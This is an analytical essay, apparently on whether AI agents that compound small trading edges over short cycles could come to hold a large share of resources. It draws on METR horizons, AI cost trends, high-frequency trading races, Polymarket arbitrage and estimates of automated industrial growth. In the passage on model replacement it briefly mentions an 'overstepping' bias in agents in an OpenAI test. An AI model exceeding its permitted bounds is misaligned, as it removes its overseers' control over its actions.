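| Both | 21 days | 27 years |
| Both, with goods arriving in 5 days | 6 days | 8 years |

Getting paid promptly saves three times as much as thinking a thousand times faster, and it requires no AI.

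The importer could also use the faster processor to have the agent compare thousands of suppliers over a full day, instead of choosing from five in 14 minutes. The cycle would be a day longer, but a better price might more than make up for the delay. In that case, machine speed raises the edge and hardly affects the cycle time.

A shorter cycle can even create an edge for an agent whose deals are no better than anyone else's. If the importer and all its rivals earn 5% per cycle, but the importer's cycle takes 50 days and theirs take 60, it completes about 7.3 cycles a year to their 6.1. Its yearly edge is the extra 1.2 cycles times ln 1.05, or about 0.06. A group of such importers would go from 1% of resources to half in about 77 years, but the edge disappears once their rivals buy the same software.

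Businesses can also shorten a cycle by paying for credit. Suppose the importer turns $100 into $105 in each 60-day cycle but can sell its unpaid invoice on day 30 for 2% less than its face value. It then has $102.90 after 30 days and, by repeating the trade, $105.88 after 60. At a 3% discount, it would have only $103.73 after 60 days and would do better to wait for payment. An agent with thin margins may not be able to afford such credit.

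Tomašev and colleagues mention physical limits in their scenarios for an economy of AI agents. They expect agents to allocate research funding much faster and in smaller portions than people do now, but experiments would still use materials and energy, and some would need the time and consent of human subjects. Robots could trade tasks, but each robot can only be in one place at a time, and building a factory takes even longer.

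### Digital cycles

When agents trade shares, data or computing time, nothing has to be shipped or invoiced, and the slowest step is often settlement, when the money or the asset changes hands. Shares in the United States have settled one business day after the trade since May 2024. Most European markets still take two days and plan to move to one in October 2027. An agent that waited for each US trade to settle would complete about 250 cycles a year and need 22 months to complete 462. However, brokers often let customers buy again before the money arrives, so a trader can complete cycles faster on credit.

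Instant transfers in euros reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. If no other step took any time, 462 cycles would take 77 minutes. But to keep a 1% edge at that pace, the agent would have to find somebody willing to trade on such bad terms 8,640 times a day, each time for an amount equal to everything it owns. The fastest traders in today's markets earn far smaller margins, which their rivals keep reducing.

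Tomašev and colleagues give an example of a much shorter cycle within a longer one. Two AI assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can spend this money on another of its user's requests long before anyone goes on holiday.

They suggest that a separate currency could partly insulate the ordinary economy from fast trading between agents, and that people might oversee its exchange for dollars. This oversight would delay agents that want to convert their gains into dollars, but not those that keep reinvesting inside the agent economy, which compound fastest.

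They also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants bargain faster and faster to get their users better deals. But more offers per second don't necessarily mean more cycles. Two assistants may exchange a thousand offers over a hotel room and still make only one booking. The extra rounds might help the stronger negotiator get a better price, but they don't return anyone's money sooner.

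### Working around the clock

A year has 8,760 hours, and a person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 of them. An agent that never stops works about 4.4 times as many hours. If each cycle takes eight hours of uninterrupted work, 462 cycles take the person 22 months and the agent 5.

The importer gains much less. Ships already sail at night, and a 30-day payment term includes weekends. Only the 10 days spent on decisions get shorter, to a little over 2, so the whole cycle falls from 60 days to about 52 and the wait from 76 years to 66. Companies can also operate continuously without AI by hiring people to work in shifts. The factor of 4.4 is an advantage over one person working normal hours, and a hospital or a shipping line already has most of it because its staff work in shifts.

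An agent also needs something useful to do at three in the morning. The agents that Bottleneck Labs tested mostly slept.

### How long agents can work without help

Continuous operation assumes that no step has to wait for a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

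METR calls this length a "time horizon", but it isn't the time an agent spends on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about five and a half.

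Succeeding half the time is not enough for long chains of cycles. To have an even chance of completing 462 cycles in a row without a failure, an agent would need a success rate of 99.85% per cycle. METR doesn't report task lengths even for a 99% success rate, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An agent can tolerate failures if it loses little in each, since its edge depends on the average gain across all cycles. But trying again doesn't always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

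Agents do worse in messier surroundings. In OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use agents, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Earlier OpenAI data covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and more than half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

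*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with estimates based on METR's tests. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates for the same models are 33 times longer than the task lengths OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios are even larger for the best models available in September, and imply that agents at the two companies reliably handled only tasks that take a person about 10 minutes. This is a good reason not to treat a test result as a measure of unattended work, although some of the companies' research tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam considers.

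METR's human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would make the task lengths 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time, however, changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, even a 33-fold gap would delay a given level of performance by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI has been widening, so performance on the company's real tasks hasn't kept up with that pace.

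A single step that needs a human can cancel the whole benefit of working at night. If an agent with a one-hour cycle needs one approval per cycle from a person who answers immediately but works normal hours, it stops when that person goes home and completes about 2,000 cycles a year instead of 8,760. The 462 cycles then take about 12 weeks instead of 19 days. Hiring two more people to approve requests in the evening and at night would restore most of the lost time.

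### Many jobs at once

An agent that has to wait for one job can start another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour day. That total adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, including agents that other agents had started, so it doesn't mean that any one agent did three days of work in a day.

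Parallel work raises turnover without changing the cycle time. If an agent commits a quarter of its money to one 60-day deal at a time and gains 1% more than its rivals on each, its edge is 0.25% per cycle. Running four such deals at once invests all its money and raises the edge to 1%, so it needs only a quarter as many cycles to build the same lead. Staggering the deals so that one finishes every 15 days would still tie up each dollar for 60 days.

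Running more deals at once helps only until the agent has committed all its money. After that, running forty deals instead of four would divide the same amount into smaller pieces. This would reduce the effect of luck if the deals succeed or fail independently, just as a group of agents with independent luck has less noisy results than its individual members.

An agent that sells its labour has no capital to divide, so it can keep adding jobs as long as it can pay for computing and find customers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates such a market in AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. The platform selects bids based on price and the agent's public reputation for that type of work. Doing a job well improves the agent's reputation, which helps it win more jobs.

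Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The platform listed 16 jobs per round, and each agent could take up to three. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the largest market share at 15.0%. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the posted budget, and it won almost every time it bid. GPT-5 bid higher and won less often but earned nearly as much, with a 14.2% share. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, got 3.7%, less than either fixed strategy.

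With the limit of three jobs, no agent could take more than 19% of those listed. Chiu and colleagues find that when the limit is high, the agents with the best reputations can accept every job they are competitive for, and work becomes more concentrated. The effect is strongest when all jobs are alike. In simulations with 100 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could find a niche.

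Those 100 agents acted at random, with no acquisitive bias, so reputation and the ability to take several jobs were enough to produce concentration. The simulation is weaker evidence about compounding, because agents couldn't spend their earnings on anything that would let them do more work. Only skill and reputation carried over between rounds, and both have a maximum. Each training session closes a tenth of the gap between an agent's current skill and a perfect score, so later sessions add less.

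Capacity for parallel work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts growth in the world's capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives the group's upper estimate of how many agents could soon exist as nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models. This growth affects shares of resources only if some parties get more of it than others.

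### What a cycle costs

A cycle is profitable only if it gains more than its computing time costs. If running an agent for one cycle costs $1 and the agent gains 1% on the money it commits, it needs to commit $100 to break even. At 0.1%, it needs to commit $1,000. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. A trading agent that cost that much to run and gained 1% a day would need a stake of $2.3 million to break even.

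The computing cost of each cycle favours large holders, because negotiating over a $10,000 order takes about as much computing as negotiating over a $100 one. At $1 per cycle and an advantage of 1%, an agent that commits $10,000 keeps an edge of 0.99% after this cost, one that commits $200 keeps 0.5%, and one that commits $50 loses money. Cheaper models shrink this gap and make smaller stakes and advantages worth pursuing.

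How fast the cost of AI is falling depends on how one measures it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

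Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates much lower rates from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu finds that quality-adjusted prices fell about 2.1-fold a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token. The next table applies each rate to the agent that needs a $100 stake to break even.

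| Measure of cost | Fall in a year | Smallest stake worth a cycle one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $8 |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | $48 |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None | $100 |

The first row fits an agent that repeats the same simple job and always switches to the cheapest model that can do it. The last row is more realistic for an agent that keeps buying the newest reasoning model. Such an agent may get a larger advantage for its money, but small trades won't become worthwhile for it.

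Costs also limit how fast an agent should run. At $1 per cycle, hourly cycles cost $8,760 a year. An agent with $10,000 that gains 1% every hour covers this bill within a few days. If it gains only 1% a year, or $100, running every hour would lose it most of its money. If prices fell 13-fold each year for two years, hourly cycles would still cost $52 a year, about half of what the agent gains, while a single yearly cycle would cost less than a cent.

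## How long an edge must last, and what fast markets show

An edge that ends too soon never produces a large share. Going from 1% to half takes a total change of 4.595 in log-odds. The group takes one step of size e in each cycle until the horizon, when rivals catch up or the rules change. The smallest edge that gets it there in time is therefore

**smallest sufficient edge = log-odds distance × cycle time / horizon**

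With yearly cycles and a ten-year horizon, a group needs an edge of 4.595 × 1 / 10, or about 46% per cycle. The table gives the edge needed in other cases.

| The edge lasts for | Yearly cycles | Monthly cycles | Daily cycles | Hourly cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | No full cycle | 77% | 2.5% | 0.10% |
| 1 year | 460% | 38% | 1.3% | 0.052% |
| 10 years | 46% | 3.8% | 0.13% | 0.0052% |
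| 30 years | 15% | 1.3% | 0.042% | 0.0017% |

These figures are logarithms, so the larger ones represent even bigger advantages than they appear to. An edge of 46% multiplies the group's odds by 1.58, and one of 460% multiplies them by 99.

Each edge in the ten-year row adds up to 0.46 over a year, about the same as the yearly edge of the founder who made $100 billion. A fast agent needs as large a yearly advantage as a slow one, but it can build that advantage from thousands of small gains. Costs can easily wipe out gains that small. If each hourly cycle costs $1 in computing, an advantage of 0.0052% per cycle doesn't cover that cost until the agent commits about $19,000.

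### When the edge shrinks

Many edges fade gradually. A group that starts with 1% of resources then reaches half only if its edges, added up over all cycles, total at least 4.595. If its edge starts at 1% and halves every 100 cycles, the sum is only about 1.44, even over unlimited cycles. That multiplies the group's odds by 4.2, so its share levels off at about 4%.

| A 1% edge halves every | Sum of all edges | Result for a group that starts with 1% |
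|---|---|---|
| 100 cycles | 1.44 | Levels off at 4% |
| 200 cycles | 2.88 | Levels off at 15% |
| 310 cycles | 4.46 | Levels off at 47% |
| 330 cycles | 4.74 | Reaches half after about 1,650 cycles |
| 400 cycles | 5.75 | Reaches half after about 930 cycles |
| 1,000 cycles | 14.4 | Reaches half after about 560 cycles |
| Never | No limit | Reaches half after 462 cycles |

The cut-off is about 320 cycles. Close to it, a forecast of *when* the group will reach half is nearly useless, because a small error in estimating how fast the edge fades changes the answer from 1,650 cycles to never.

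How an edge fades also matters. Suppose it falls to half its original size after 100 cycles, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. For the first 100 cycles, this edge would be hard to distinguish from one that halves every 100 cycles. But it fades more slowly after that, and the group does eventually reach half, after about 10,000 cycles.

### Erosion by the calendar and erosion by the trade

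Some edges wear out with time, however often the agent uses them. A tax loophole may close in December, or a rival may release a better product next spring. Others wear out as the agent uses them. A customer who gets a bad deal may bargain harder next time, and a trader who buys an underpriced share pushes its price up.

Speed helps an agent when its edge erodes over calendar time, because it completes more cycles before the edge is gone, but not when the edge erodes with each trade. The table compares the two cases for a group that starts with 1% of resources and has a 1% edge in its first cycle.

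| Cycle time | Edge halves every 100 days | Edge halves every 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A week | Levels off at 1.2% | Levels off at 4% |
| A day | Levels off at 4% | Levels off at 4% |
| An hour | Reaches half after 21 days | Levels off at 4% |

Switching from daily to hourly cycles raises the group's share from 4% to half in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the group only reaches the same 4% sooner.

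Real edges probably erode in both ways. Much depends on whether the losing side notices. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market didn't notice, but professional traders watch their losses much more closely.

### Profits that don't grow with capital

An agent may also keep its advantage but run out of places to use it. Suppose the group with $1 million in a $100 million market is the only one that knows how to exploit a mispricing worth $100,000 a year, and nobody else's holdings change. The group's holdings grow by 10% in the first year, and at that rate it would hold half of the market in 48 years. But the mispricing is still worth only $100,000 a year as the group grows, so its growth rate falls to 5% at $2 million and 1% at $10 million. At $100,000 a year, the group needs 980 years to reach half.

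It may never get there. Suppose everyone, including the group, also earns 5% a year on everything they own. The fixed $100,000 a year then shrinks relative to the growing market, and the group's share levels off at about 2.9%. At 5% interest, $100,000 a year forever is worth $2 million today, so in the long run the group does just as well as if it had received $2 million at the start.

Speed makes little difference when the pool of profit is fixed. A faster agent might collect the whole $100,000 by February instead of December, but it would then have to wait for next year's pool. It could also take a larger share of a pool it splits with slower rivals, up to all of it.

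### When a new model takes over

AI developers now replace their leading models within months. GPT-6 Astra, which led the vending-machine results in September 2026, had a successor by the end of November.

Replacing a model can end its edge, but the account owners keep the money. Suppose a group starts with 1% of the money, uses a model that gives it a 1% edge in each daily cycle, and replaces its model every 180 days. When the first replacement arrives, the group has 5.7%. If the replacement has no edge, the group's share stays at 5.7%. If it has an equally large disadvantage, the share falls back to 1% over the next 180 days. If each replacement has the same edge as the original, the group reaches half while using its third model.

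If each new model is as likely to have a 1% disadvantage as a 1% edge, the group would have a 23% chance of holding more than half after seven models, or about three and a half years. That chance is substantial, but it comes from a lucky run of models rather than a lasting bias.

A bias can outlive a model if it comes from training methods that the developer keeps using. It can also vanish from one model to the next, as overstepping did in OpenAI's test. Rivals can soon weaken an edge based on ability by buying a similar ability cheaply.

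### Races measured in microseconds

Electronic stock markets are a natural test of this because trading firms there already compete at machine speed. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how often these firms race each other and how much they earn from it.

A race starts when public news makes a price out of date. For example, if an American share index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related shares in London become too cheap. Several firms rush to buy at the old price, while the sellers rush to cancel their offers. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the earliest message usually wins. Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

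Ordinary market data leave out losing orders because they arrive too late to change anything. Aquilina and his co-authors obtained the London Stock Exchange's own records of every message over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed ones. They found about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute, in the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers allowed a message to win even though it had arrived slightly later than a losing one.

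The average race was worth a little over half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), or about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. But races made up 22% of all trading in FTSE 100 shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms worldwide compete for about $5 billion a year in share markets alone. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses.

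Newer research still relies on these London data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines CME, the Chicago futures exchange, where orders also arrive within microseconds of each other. It treats races as the leading explanation but can't confirm them, because CME's public data don't include failed attempts.

### Why fast traders don't own the stock market

These firms exist to make money, and the best of them win thousands of races a day. If a small edge and a short cycle were enough for one firm to acquire everything, one of them should have done so by now.

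The London figures show how quickly that would happen if gains compounded fully. Race profits were 0.0042% of all trading, and about a fifth of trading took place in races, so a winner made roughly 0.02% on the money it put into a race. A firm that staked everything on each of the 537 daily races in a single share, and won them all, would have an edge of roughly 10% a day. It would go from holding 1% of all resources to holding half in about nine weeks.

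But a profit of £2 at 0.02% implies that only about £10,000 changes hands in the average race, which is 0.001% of the holdings of a firm with £1 billion. A firm with more money can't trade more in a race, because the outdated offer is limited in size. Turnover per race therefore falls as a share of the firm's holdings as it grows, so racing behaves like a fixed pool of profit.

The pool is also small compared with the world's listed shares, which are worth more than $100 trillion. If a single firm won the entire $5 billion every year, had no costs and spent it all on shares, it would need about 10,000 years to own half of them, assuming the pool grew in step with the market. An investor who replaces a whole portfolio once a year loses about 0.005% of it to the racers.

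The firms also have to pay for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, specialised chips and space on the roofs of exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Faster rivals exploit any firm that doesn't invest in speed, so all the firms invest and compete away their profits. Aquilina and colleagues write that a race once took milliseconds and now takes microseconds or less. Speeds have risen at least a thousandfold, but a firm gains an edge only if its rivals don't speed up as well.

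Cryptocurrency trading shows a similar pattern. Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, looked for traders who convert one currency into another through a third. For example, one bitcoin buys 30 ether directly, but it also buys 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin sells for more than about 0.0000515 ether, the trader ends up with more than 30 ether. Public trading data don't include traders' identities, so the researchers matched pairs of trades by their amounts and timing.

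The paper reports 402 million likely detours on Binance, the largest exchange, between 2017 and 2023. They made $31.2 million in total after fees, or about 8 cents each, while the exchange handled more than $20 trillion of trading. Over time, the time between the two trades in a detour shrank to 10 milliseconds or less, and the profit per detour also fell.

Some trading firms have still become very rich, though not from races alone. Jane Street, an American firm trading mostly its own money, took in a record $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its trading revenue for the year to mid-August was over $40 billion, eight times the estimate for all share-market races worldwide. It makes much of its money as a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell and profits from the difference between the two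 prices.

Jane Street has also moved into longer-held bets that tie up more capital, according to 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026). One possible reason, which the report doesn't give, is that fast trading can't absorb all the money it generates. The slower bets are much riskier. In July 2026, the firm lost about $15 billion, partly through a stake in an AI-focused hedge fund and partly on Asian shares. The loss was nearly as much as the firm had taken in during its record quarter, and July was its first losing month in about ten years.

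### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events by trading shares. Its trading records are public, so anyone can follow individual accounts. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. One of each always pays $1, so a trader who buys the pair for 97 cents gains 3 cents whatever happens.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such arbitrage in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made $39.6 million from it. About $29 million came from mismatched prices in questions with several possible answers, such as which candidate will win an election. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each, and the top ten accounts made 21% of the total.

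Much of this money may not have been risk-free. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about an hour apart as parts of the same trade. Someone who bought YES at noon, changed their mind and bought NO at 12:50 after its price had fallen would look like an arbitrageur, though the price could just as well have moved against them.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used a stricter test, counting a profit only if a trader assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares and converted them through a Polymarket tool within about ten seconds. They excluded simple YES–NO pairs because Polymarket treats both sides as one set of offers, and any gaps between them seem to be data errors. For the same twelve months, they found $291,424 in profit, about 1% of the comparable $29 million. The two studies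 measure different things, but the difference is large enough that the $39.6 million shouldn't be read as proven arbitrage.

The conversion tool is also a rare test of how much cycle time matters. Suppose candidates A, B and C are running for office. A NO share on A plus a NO share on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C. The tool lets traders instantly exchange the two NO shares for the cash and the YES share. If the NO shares cost $1.15 together and a YES share on C sells for 18 cents, the trader makes 3 cents and has the money back within seconds. Polymarket has no tool for the reverse exchange, so a trader who finds a bargain on that side has to hold the shares until the election is over.

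Of the $1.12 million that Gebele and colleagues found over their whole sample, 97% came from quick conversions. In a separate sample from spring 2026, they found 2,098 mispricings on the side without a tool and 36 on the side with one. Traders apparently remove mispricings quickly where they can reuse their money at once and tolerate them where they have to wait, so a short cycle attracts the competition that reduces an edge.

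The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024. It fell to about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to 8 cents by early 2026, halving roughly every six months. Gebele and colleagues think growing competition is a likely cause, though the mix of markets also changed. A profit in cents isn't an edge in the sense used so far, but the rate of decline is a useful guide. If a 1% edge in daily cycles halved every six months, it would raise a group's share of resources from 1% to about 12% and no further.

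In basketball betting, some of these opportunities can take only a little money. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 games played over one month. It found only seven cases in which the two sides of a single bet were mispriced, but 290 in which two related bets were priced inconsistently, such as one on a team to win and another on its margin of victory. The median return in the 290 cases was 1.01%, and half of them disappeared within 16 seconds.

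A trader who could put all their money into each of the 290 cases in turn, earning 1.01% each time, would multiply it by 18 in a month. But in 77% of the cases, only about 15 shares were on offer, worth less than $15 in total. At the median return, each of these cases would make 15 cents, and together they would make about $33. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this kind of arbitrage only works for small amounts.

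### Whether winners keep winning

Most Polymarket traders bet on what they think will happen rather than practise arbitrage, and a few of them make most of the money. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a forthcoming conference paper, put the top 1%'s share at 89.2% in 2026, but they seem to count the top 1% of all accounts, including the two thirds that lost money. That group is larger, so its share should be higher.

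Some of this concentration only reflects who trades the most. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the most active 1% of accounts accounted for 79.2% of trading by value. Even if every winner had earned the same return per dollar traded, profits would be highly concentrated.

Automated accounts probably do much of this trading. A Bloomberg analysis, described in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, found that the 5% of accounts that behaved like bots made 75% of the trades by volume. Together these accounts made $131 million, most of it in 823 accounts that each made over $100,000. The less active traders lost the same amount.

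All these figures describe accounts, not people. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and that several people may share one. A trader who splits a fortune across twenty accounts makes profits look less concentrated than they are.

An edge has to persist to compound, and the evidence on whether edges persist is mixed. The most positive result comes from a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, which covers 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events still looked skilled in another, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. Gómez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* finds that about 3% of accounts profit persistently, at the expense of the majority.

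Large profits alone were a poor sign of skill. The researchers replayed each trader's bets 10,000 times with random outcomes, and only 12% of the biggest winners did better than this benchmark. About 60% of the winners who seemed merely lucky went on to lose money in the other set of events.

Other studies found less persistence. Akey and colleagues describe monthly results as modestly persistent but warn that the way traders enter the sample could explain this. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts with good records and found that the odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times as high after a profitable week as after other weeks. Given one account that would make money the next week and one that wouldn't, the model that used the most information picked the profitable one 68% of the time. When they left out accounts whose profit in the previous week was exactly zero, that fell to 58%, not far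 above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the apparent persistence probably came from inactive accounts, whose results are easy to predict.

Jia and Sun also tried to profit by copying the winners. Their program bought $1 of shares each time a successful account made a suitable trade. After 20 real purchases, it had lost $3.04. A simulated version made 283 purchases and gained $44, but a single bet on the price of ether brought in $56, so the other bets lost money overall. The real copies usually went through about two minutes after the original trade, and 13 of the 20 cost more per share. That delay may protect good traders from imitation and so help their edge last longer.

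An edge can also come from sources other than speed. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones tend to accept the price on offer. In London, by contrast, the six fastest firms mostly accepted other traders' outdated prices.

### Concentrated profits and concentrated wealth

A small group can take nearly all the profits without ever holding much of the wealth. Suppose a thousand players each bring $100 to a weekly poker night, and the same ten players always win, taking a total of $5,000 from the others. The top 1% of players make all the profits, but because they spend their winnings before the next game, they start each week with only 1% of the money.

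If the winners kept their money in the game and the others brought nothing new, the winners' share would grow. Prediction markets lie somewhere in between, because traders can withdraw profits at any time and losers can top up their accounts from their wages. Winners who leave their profits in may also find too few good bets, as with the basketball games.

None of the Polymarket studies reports what share of the market's money the winners hold, or how that share changes. To test the compounding argument, researchers would need each account's balance over time and a way to link accounts that belong to the same person. They could then check whether the log-odds of the share held by a group chosen in advance rise in a straight line.

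Newcomers have probably kept the winners' share down. The Jerusalem Post reports that Polymarket's active accounts rose from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 two years later, while monthly trading grew 600-fold, from $3.3 million to $1.98 billion. If the money held on the site grew as fast as trading did, someone who multiplied their balance by 100 in those two years would have ended with a sixth of their original share of that money.

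## Reinvestment across a whole economy

Productive capital, such as machines, buildings and power stations, can absorb far more reinvested profit than arbitrage can, because a factory that makes machines can equip another factory, while a trading firm soon runs out of outdated prices to exploit. In a whole economy, a cycle is the time capital takes to produce as much capital again, so the natural measure of speed is how long the economy takes to double.

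Suppose a group holds 1% of all capital, and its capital grows at 1.1 times the rate of everyone else's. Each time everyone else's capital doubles, the group's grows 2.14-fold. Its edge per doubling is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, so it needs about 66 doublings to hold half of all capital. The table compares this group with one whose advantage is a fixed percentage point a year, for example because it pays lower fees.

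| Everyone else's capital doubles every | Wait if growth rate is 10% higher | Wait if growth rate is one point a year higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1,300 years | 460 years |
| Year | 66 years | 460 years |
| Month | 5.5 years | 460 years |

Faster growth, like faster trading, shortens the time resources take to concentrate only if the advantage recurs with each doubling. A factory design that copies itself 10% faster than others has such an advantage.

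Sixty-six doublings is also more growth than any economy could manage. If energy use rises in step with capital, then after about 13 doublings the economy would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the group would hold only 2.4%. After 44, the economy would need the Sun's entire output, and the group would hold 18%. To reach half within 13 doublings, the group's growth rate would have to be about 50% higher than everyone else's.

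### How fast automated industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Binder assumes that AI can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and can therefore operate robots, but assumes no other new technology.

The estimate uses US government tables from 2017 that list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steel mills need ore and electricity, machine makers need steel, and power stations need machines. If robots do all the work, industry can make everything it uses, including the robots. The mathematician John von Neumann's method then gives the whole system's maximum growth rate.

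A $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy doubles much more slowly because robots also need buildings, power and machine tools, which take longer to reproduce. The next table gives Binder's estimates, including one from the technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026).

| Conditions | Time to double |
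|---|---|
| Industry reinvests all its output | About a year |
| Industry reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replace fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run for the same hours as today | Just over two years |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About four years, then another two |

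The start is slow because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and has few of the machine tools that robot factories require. Most factories also take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Builders commit materials gradually, so a six-month project delays the average piece of capital by about three months. Even with these delays, Binder's economy doubles in well under two years.

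Raw materials matter less at first. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is scarcer, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil.

A reader of the technical version suspected that computer chips would be the real bottleneck, because chip production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that the calculation might miss the problem by grouping chips into a broader industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how long robot factories take to build and whether component makers can keep up. Software doesn't face these limits because anyone can copy it.

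In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought report that the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. They tentatively estimate that robots building more robots with current physical technology would double in number in about a year. They think nanotechnology might eventually allow the amount of physical labour to double in days or weeks.

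All these figures describe growth in the economy as a whole, which by itself leaves everyone's share unchanged.

### The effect of saving

Shares of capital do change if some owners save more than others, and they change faster when returns are high. Suppose a group reinvests all the income from its capital and everyone else reinvests 80%. At a 5% return, the group's capital grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, a difference of one percentage point. At a 50% return, the difference is ten points. The table shows how long the group takes to go from 1% of all capital to half at each return.

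| Return on capital | Group reinvests 100%, others 80% | Group reinvests 81%, others 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460 years | 9,200 years |
| 10% | 230 years | 4,600 years |
| 50% | 46 years | 920 years |
| 100% | 23 years | 460 years |

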